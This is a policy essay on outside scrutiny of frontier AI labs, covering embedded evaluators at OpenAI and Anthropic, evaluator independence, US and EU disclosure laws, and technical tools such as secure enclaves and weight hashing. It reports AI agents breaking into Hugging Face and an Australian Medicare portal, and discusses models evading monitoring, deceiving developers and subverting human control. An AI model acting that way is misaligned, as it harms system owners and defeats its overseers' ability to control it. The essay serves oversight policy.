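Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. The promise followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

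OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Their tasks differ considerably:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using snapshots of the model, records of its training and monitoring logs. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
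- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems right, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

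Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw chains of thought, and to many transcripts from past training and testing. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

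Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The public knows least about those models, so an outside opinion on them would add the most. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees the company and can act on the findings, but it isn't an outside party as a regulator is.

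Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the error that Google described in October. Apollo would have to find the training record or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

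Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to raise a concern quietly. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

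Mowshowitz judges that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but may satisfy the weaker commitment in the White House Accord. He also welcomes it, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible partners or give them difficult questions. Both judgments seem right. METR's access to the records of a major training run could reveal things that no test of a finished model would, even without access to Slack messages.

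Google and Meta allowed METR to use their internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had also obtained independent assessments from outside firms, including Apollo. These were tests of a model, a narrower arrangement than placing evaluators inside the company.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who pays | What outsiders see | Who controls publication |
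|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic programmes | The researcher, if the company approves the application | The company, in credits | Mostly released models | The researcher |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | Anthropic, by writing the argument | METR's donors | A fuller report and answers to questions | METR, subject to confidentiality |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | METR | METR's donors, with free model use | Internal models and private information from four companies | METR, but companies approve non-public facts |
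| METR inside Anthropic | Mainly METR, within agreed access | METR's donors, with free model use | Internal tools, data and staff | METR; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Agreed in advance | Not stated in the announcements | Selected models, training data, logs and staff | Apollo; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Agreed in advance | Transluce's donors; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Transluce, except on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

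### Whether METR can check Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. The essay appeared in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms.

On METR's independence, Gyges cites its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from laboratories but accepts free model use worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to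 its president.

The free credits are weaker evidence of dependence than they look, because METR spends them on testing the company's models and would have no use for most of them otherwise. The grant is about a seventh of the $71 million METR raised this year, so losing a grant of that size would hurt the organisation but not close it. The social ties are harder to dismiss, since friendship can affect which questions an evaluator thinks of asking, and that effect would not appear on a disclosure form.

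METR's published record suggests that it judges the laboratories independently. It publicly called Anthropic's February argument inadequate, and it later thought that Anthropic might already have passed a threshold the company said it had not. Yet each time it agreed that the immediate risk of catastrophe was low. The risk may have been low, or METR may be too trusting, and outsiders can't tell which without the private evidence.

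Gyges's point about staff depends partly on what one expects METR to do. METR had about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, so it cannot watch everything the company does. But its November assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and still changed what outsiders knew about the pace of AI research. Six people working full-time for a year could do more than ten times as much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission often has only two or three resident inspectors at a power plant, though unlike METR, those inspectors have detailed rules to check and the support of a large agency.

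Gyges's objection about authority is his most persuasive, although he ranks it as the least serious. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its government supervisor for being awkward. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other work, and METR could only report this. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions.

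METR has publicity, which can make secrecy embarrassing for a laboratory but can't replace a power to compel disclosure. After the November redactions, a House of Commons committee demanded the full report, and Anthropic had to defend its refusal in public.

Gyges would prefer an ordinary audit firm with an enforceable contract. Such a firm could at least be harder to remove. Accenture has the staff, but Anthropic is its paying client. A contract gives the auditor authority only if the laboratory agrees to terms it might later regret. A government can impose such terms without the laboratory's consent.

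### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted method for checking it. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence in inventive ways, and publishing as much of it as they can.

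This would partly answer Gyges. If readers can judge the evidence for themselves, they have less reason to worry about the evaluator's friendships and funding, though they still have to trust the evaluator not to lie or omit awkward facts. Cotra adds that scientists outside the companies have different incentives from company staff, because a catastrophe would harm them as much but faster progress would benefit them less.

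By Cotra's account, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this standard. It included an appendix on methods, though not METR's prompts or code, and Cotra says a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as its authors. METR's report on research speed fell far short, because evidence about research speed overlaps with trade secrets in a way that an account of an incident usually doesn't.

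So evidence is hardest to publish on the questions where readers most need to rely on the evaluator's independence. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models has the same effect. Readers would have a better reason to believe a conclusion on these questions, even with the evidence redacted, if a second evaluator with the same access but different funders reached it separately. Anthropic could arrange a second evaluation now by giving SecureBio or Accenture the material that METR saw.

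### The AEF-1 standard

Readers can also judge an evaluation better if they know its terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations including METR and Transluce, has published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under this standard, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts that bear on the evaluation. A checklist covers matters such as shareholdings and whether staff also work for the company or its direct competitors.

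Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to comply with the standard, discloses that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It had carried out no paid evaluations and had no revenue from the companies themselves. These figures are useful to readers of Transluce's forthcoming report on OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

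In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry, and to charities that share its concerns, to call themselves independent. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the 19-page AEF-1 standard misses things that medical journal editors cover in conflict-of-interest policies of about one page.

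The checklist's employment question covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time, so someone who left the company last month or is waiting to hear about a job there can truthfully answer no. In METR's November assessment, the answer was no even though one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the discussions elsewhere in the report, so the omission was a flaw in the checklist. Bak-Coleman's other example reflects less well on METR. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR, but its checklist does not mention the researcher's OpenAI job.

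A time limit would fix this fairly easily. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months of a paper's submission. Under that rule, authors would disclose many ties, because people in this field often move between laboratories and evaluators, but readers could decide which ties mattered.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor of the evaluated company from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter. They let a guideline panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote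 on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also considers AEF-1 too lenient about evaluators' family, friends and colleagues, and about donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In one invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch this.

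An evaluator may also soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back. A declaration form can't remove that incentive, but an agreement could weaken it by guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the first report concludes. Transluce has only said that it intends to return to OpenAI for a more complete assessment in early 2027, and the two have not finalised the details.

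## What the law requires laboratories to disclose

The evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can stay only as long as those companies allow it. A law can require a laboratory to report to an authority it did not choose and cannot dismiss. By early December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws for frontier models, but only the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of SB 315's duties start a year later.

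The EU column below includes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
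| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| What they must report | Technical documentation, risk assessments, serious incidents | Safety framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, critical safety incidents | As in California, plus a statement of who owns the company | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
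| To whom | The Commission's AI Office; summaries to the public | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
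| What they may redact | Sensitive details in public versions | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in published documents | As in California | As in California, and also in the state's copy of the audit report |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

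### How the laws differ

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supplied most of the definitions, word for word, for two other state acts: the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it could take effect, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three set their threshold by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so it covers more models, and it has no revenue test. In California, a start-up that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the law's penalty clause mentions only large developers.

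The American fines are small. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. SB 53 originally set its maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, but lawmakers reduced it. Bad publicity would probably worry a large laboratory more than the fine.

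The state laws require a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Outsiders therefore at least learn that something is missing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, if necessary on the company's premises and without taking notes, but when state officials ask for the auditor's report, the company can give them a redacted copy. An auditor whom the laboratory hired and paid would then know more than the state, although trade-secret law seldom prevents a company from showing its secrets to a regulator.

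The Illinois audit also checks whether a company followed its own framework and made the required disclosures, not whether its models are safe. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. The law forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, but allows the company to pay for the audit. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm with Accenture's business ties to Anthropic could audit the company.

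### Attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

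Congress could override the states directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. For someone who cares mainly about safety, the Senate draft might be a good exchange, depending on whether it kept the states' reporting duties.

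Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Each of the states already lets a company report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's own, if the state has designated that standard as at least equivalent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and audits.

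### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires a company to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, or that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

If the company's answers are not enough, or the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. American and British government testers, by contrast, rely on the company's agreement.

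The AI Office could use the two powers together. If it suspected that a laboratory had penalised its model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, as Google once did by accident, it could request the training records under Article 91. If these were unclear, it could examine the model under Article 92 and look for shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention. Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code, to secure the data, and to ask only for what is strictly necessary. A company therefore can't refuse a valid request merely because the information is secret.

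The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency.

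The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A tester with access only to the model could not answer these questions.

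Public accounts describe the Commission requesting information, but not conducting an evaluation under Article 92. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat may make companies answer the requests more fully, but the Commission has not yet shown that it can run a demanding test itself.

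The reach of these powers is also uncertain. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and legal experts dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents. The Act's coverage is least clear for a model that a laboratory in San Francisco uses only for its own research.

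### What counts as appropriate access

The Code of Practice goes further on outside testing than the American laws do. California requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and to state how much they were involved with each new model. A company could comply by reporting that third parties were hardly involved. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its riskiest models. It can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

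The Code requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators but does not specify how deep that access must be. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. The appropriate access depends on the risk and the evaluation method, and the company can consider the danger that its model will leak. Charnock and colleagues' three access levels are one proposal for defining the requirement more precisely.

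The flexibility is sensible because a fixed list of tools would soon be out of date. But the company first decides what is appropriate, and it has reasons to prefer a shallow test. Unless the AI Office says what it considers inadequate, "appropriate" may come to mean whatever most companies already offer. The Office could use its requests for information about external evaluation to compare companies' practices and set a minimum.

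### Summaries of internal use

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York, the state must agree to any different schedule, which helps prevent companies from reporting too rarely.

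These summaries can cover models that no outside tester will see, such as the two in Anthropic's August risk report that the company had no plans to release. A quarterly summary could also describe how a model behaves after employees give it access to the company's code, including any attempts to get around monitoring. Testers who receive a finished model for two weeks cannot observe this earlier behavior.

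Employees examine logs and test results and the company writes an assessment of them, but the state receives only a summary of that assessment. The duty also covers only assessments that exist, so a company that made none would have nothing to send. However, the company would probably be breaking its own framework, which must explain how it assesses risk from internal use.

SB 53 makes the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies disclose their internal-use assessments to the public. Confidentiality probably makes the summaries more candid, but it also prevents forecasters from seeing them. From 2027 the Office will publish yearly figures on incidents, without naming companies, but the law does not require similar figures on internal use.

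### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees know what a company left out of its summary. SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish *covered employees* who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

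Such an employee can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee sues over a punishment and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

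Under SB 53, a safety researcher who finds that managers removed a worrying result from a risk assessment could lawfully tell the Attorney General. No outside test of the model would reveal the removal. An engineer who found the same thing while fixing a server might not count as a covered employee, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it. The law also does not protect a private conversation with METR or Apollo, even if their staff are working on site.

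Illinois protects much the same group of employees. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and also covers contractors and former staff. This broader protection suits an industry where people change jobs often and may feel free to talk only after leaving.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

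OpenAI had to report the breach under SB 53 only if it was a *critical safety incident*, which means one of these:

- Someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

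A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in with minor effects falls far below those thresholds. The last item on the list could apply if the agent hid its actions from OpenAI, but entering someone else's portal does not in itself deceive the developer. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report. The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition, so they probably would not have required one either, even if they had been in force.

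If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 30 June, and the breach had qualified for reporting, it would have had to report it by 15 July in California and by 3 July in New York. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours as soon as a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Both states' deadlines would have been short enough, but neither helps if the company has not noticed the intrusion.

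A report might not have reached Australia anyway. California's officials can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. New York's officials are allowed, but not required, to pass them to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government.

The EU's rules come closer. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the Code, and it notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. However, the harm from the Medicare breach occurred outside Europe, and in June the Commission could not yet fine companies for failing to report. Any report would have gone to Brussels, with no guarantee that officials there would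 tell the Australian government.

Data-breach laws, including Australia's, generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. That organisation can only report an intrusion it has detected, and here OpenAI was in a better position to know. A fairly simple rule would have worked, requiring any developer that learns its model has got past the access controls on someone else's system to tell the owner within 72 hours, whatever the damage. This would produce some trivial reports, but it would also let owners check their logs while the evidence was fresh and fix the vulnerability.

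### Securities law

Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The threshold covers expected as well as observed speed-ups, and Anthropic did not base the statement on observations of current models. The filing can therefore be consistent with the Mythos 5.2 system card from the day before, though someone who read only the card would have come away with a different impression.

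Securities law encourages this kind of disclosure because investors can sue over an S-1 that misstates a material fact or omits one it should have included. The possible damages are much larger than California's $1 million penalty. A filing is also public, so forecasters see it at the same time as everyone else. It is hard to know how much the law contributed here, since METR had published its own estimate five days earlier and Anthropic might have acknowledged the threshold anyway.

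Rapid progress is good news for investors as well as a risk, so a laboratory selling shares has a reason to exaggerate it. The laboratory also has a reason to be frank, because it could be sued for misleading people. The filing did not include the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment, so a forecaster should treat the statement as a serious claim but not as a measurement.

The duty to disclose depends on what matters to a reasonable investor. A model that is slightly better at evading its monitors may matter a great deal to a regulator but barely affect the share price, especially at a company with many other businesses, such as Google's parent, Alphabet. The Medicare breach might not have been material to OpenAI's investors. US rules require listed companies to report cybersecurity incidents within four business days of judging them material, but this requirement is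 mainly about attacks on the company's own systems. It would not normally cover a break-in by the company's agent into someone else's systems.

### Whether regulators can use what they receive

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues made an early case in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers should share their safety-critical information with government, the rest of the industry and civil society. They argued that this could help developers manage risks better and help lawmakers write rules that address real problems.

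Voluntary reporting could achieve some of this, but a company can stop when it has bad news to report. A legal duty to report binds reluctant companies too, and it keeps a candid company from looking worse than a rival that discloses nothing. It also produces reports in a common form, so an official could notice that three laboratories had the same weakness in their monitoring when each thought it was the only one.

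One objection is that regulators won't be able to assess the documents they receive. It is strongest in California, whose Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. If six large developers send quarterly summaries to three states, officials will receive 72 documents a year from people who know far more about the models than they do. Even expert readers need more than a summary. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey because it had the full argument and could ask questions, whereas an official who read only that the risk was "very low" would have had no reason to object.

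New York and Illinois partly address this by charging large developers the cost of administering the state's law, so the state agencies should be able to pay for some expertise. New York's office can also write rules requiring further reports. Illinois will have its auditors, although they check compliance rather than the science. The AI Office is best placed, because it can ask follow-up questions and test the model if the answers are poor.

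A written summary has some use even if nobody reads it closely, because it makes a false statement easier to prove after an accident. In all three states, a developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. To prevent the accident, however, a regulator must be able to find the weak point in a summary beforehand. SB 53 would be considerably more useful for this if it let the Office of Emergency Services see the assessment behind a summary and question the people who wrote it.

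## Technical ways to answer a question without handing over the data

A regulator that collects a laboratory's records has to keep them safe, and a laboratory may refuse to hand them over if the law doesn't require it to. Several techniques let an outsider get the answer to a specific question while the model or the records stay private. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined combines some of them in software for outside researchers. The techniques differ in who has to trust whom, and the computation they require ranges from a few additions to many times what is needed to run the model.

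### Structured access

*Structured access* means using a model through an interface that allows certain operations while the weights stay on the company's machines. Toby Shevlane proposed it in 2022 as a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it private. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what kinds of access outside researchers would need.

Through such an interface, a tester could suppress the pattern of activations that accompanies a model's suspicion of a test:

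1. The tester sends 1,000 prompts and asks the company's server to suppress the pattern while the model answers.
2. The server checks that the tester's account allows this operation, carries it out and logs it.
3. The tester gets two sets of answers, with and without the pattern, and counts how many differ.

Most of the company's cost is building and maintaining each operation it offers. The company also has to judge how much the answers reveal together, since Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of commercial models from the scores those models returned.

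Structured access protects the company's secrets much better than the tester's. The tester normally has to reveal its questions to the company, which may then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The tester also has to trust the company about which model is on the server.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is hardware that runs an agreed computation on private data and releases only the agreed result. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

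The parties need to know that the enclave is running the program they agreed to. In a process called *attestation*, the chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as the enclave starts, then signs the list with a key built into the hardware. If the company had altered the program to copy the test questions, the fingerprint would change, and the tester could withhold the questions.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. One query went as follows:

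1. Each side put its asset on its own server, beside a mock version with the same format and invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using only the mock versions, and submitted it with rules about what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.
3. Anthropic and the institute each read the program and the rules, and signed their approval. They could also check the attestation for themselves.
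4. The two servers sent the real assets to the enclave through encrypted channels, and the enclave ran the program.
5. The enclave sent the result to the researcher, deleted everything else and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call, but moving the data, running the program and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The enclave hardware slows a GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI models) by less than 5%, so most of the time went to work done by people. A real evaluation would take much longer to approve than one with five rows of public data, because security staff and lawyers would have to read a longer program with more at stake. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once.

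Someone has to read the program carefully, because the enclave will release whatever the approved program outputs. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about ten bits of information, while a large model's weights contain trillions of bits. A program that returned long transcripts could be used to smuggle out far more data than one that returned a score.

### A pilot with real secrets

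In August 2026 Google announced a test of a Gemini model in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts.

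This test went well beyond the 2024 pilot, but Flash-Lite is a small model that had been on sale for about a year. Google risked less than it would have with an unreleased flagship model, and the test came too late to affect Flash-Lite's release.

The pilot's enclaves were in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep secrets from Google. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer and usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Google had little reason to attack its own pilot, but an intelligence agency with classified questions might want the hardware housed elsewhere.

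Model size is another limit. According to the workshop summary, current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Such a model has to be spread over many chips, and Trask and colleagues note that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model's design.

Hiding a tester's prompts from the laboratory also removes a safeguard, because the laboratory can't notice if someone with a stolen login is using a helpful-only model to plan an attack. The risk is smaller when the enclave runs only a fixed program that the laboratory has approved, but then the tester can't improvise.

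Enclaves can support more than black-box tests. Tinfoil (2026), whose enclaves the think tank Pour Demain used, reports a trial with an open-source UK AISI tool for studying models' internals. Pour Demain's proposed design would let testers record and alter activations and compute some gradients. Tinfoil measured a modest overhead of 33–38%, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

Much of the money so far has gone into developing the software. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

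### Fingerprints of a model

An enclave can show which file of weights it loaded, but not that the company will sell the same model to customers. The company can address this by making a *commitment*, which fixes a piece of data now so that somebody can check later whether it has changed.

The simplest method uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

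A laboratory would hash the weights when outside testing began and publish the hash. On release day, an inspector would hash the files on the machines that serve customers and compare the two hashes. Hashing takes minutes. This comparison could have shown whether customers got the same weights as the early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR observed.

Comparing fingerprints can't show how much a model has changed. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. A mismatch is a reason to ask questions and perhaps to repeat some tests. A match can also mislead, because the company may have changed the system prompt or the filters without changing the weights. The company should therefore hash the system prompt and filters as well.

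Commitments could help forecasters too. A laboratory could commit to an unreleased model's scores on the day its staff got the model, and reveal them six months later. Forecasters would then know that the laboratory had not changed the scores in the meantime.

The laboratory must attach a long random number to the score before hashing it, and later reveal both together. Otherwise, if the score is a percentage with one decimal place, a rival could hash all 1,001 possible values and see which one matches the published hash. The laboratory must also publish exactly one commitment for each score, or it could commit to ten different scores and later reveal only the most flattering.

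### Zero-knowledge proofs

An inspector who hashes the weights of a closed model needs access to them. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes that need by letting a laboratory prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data.

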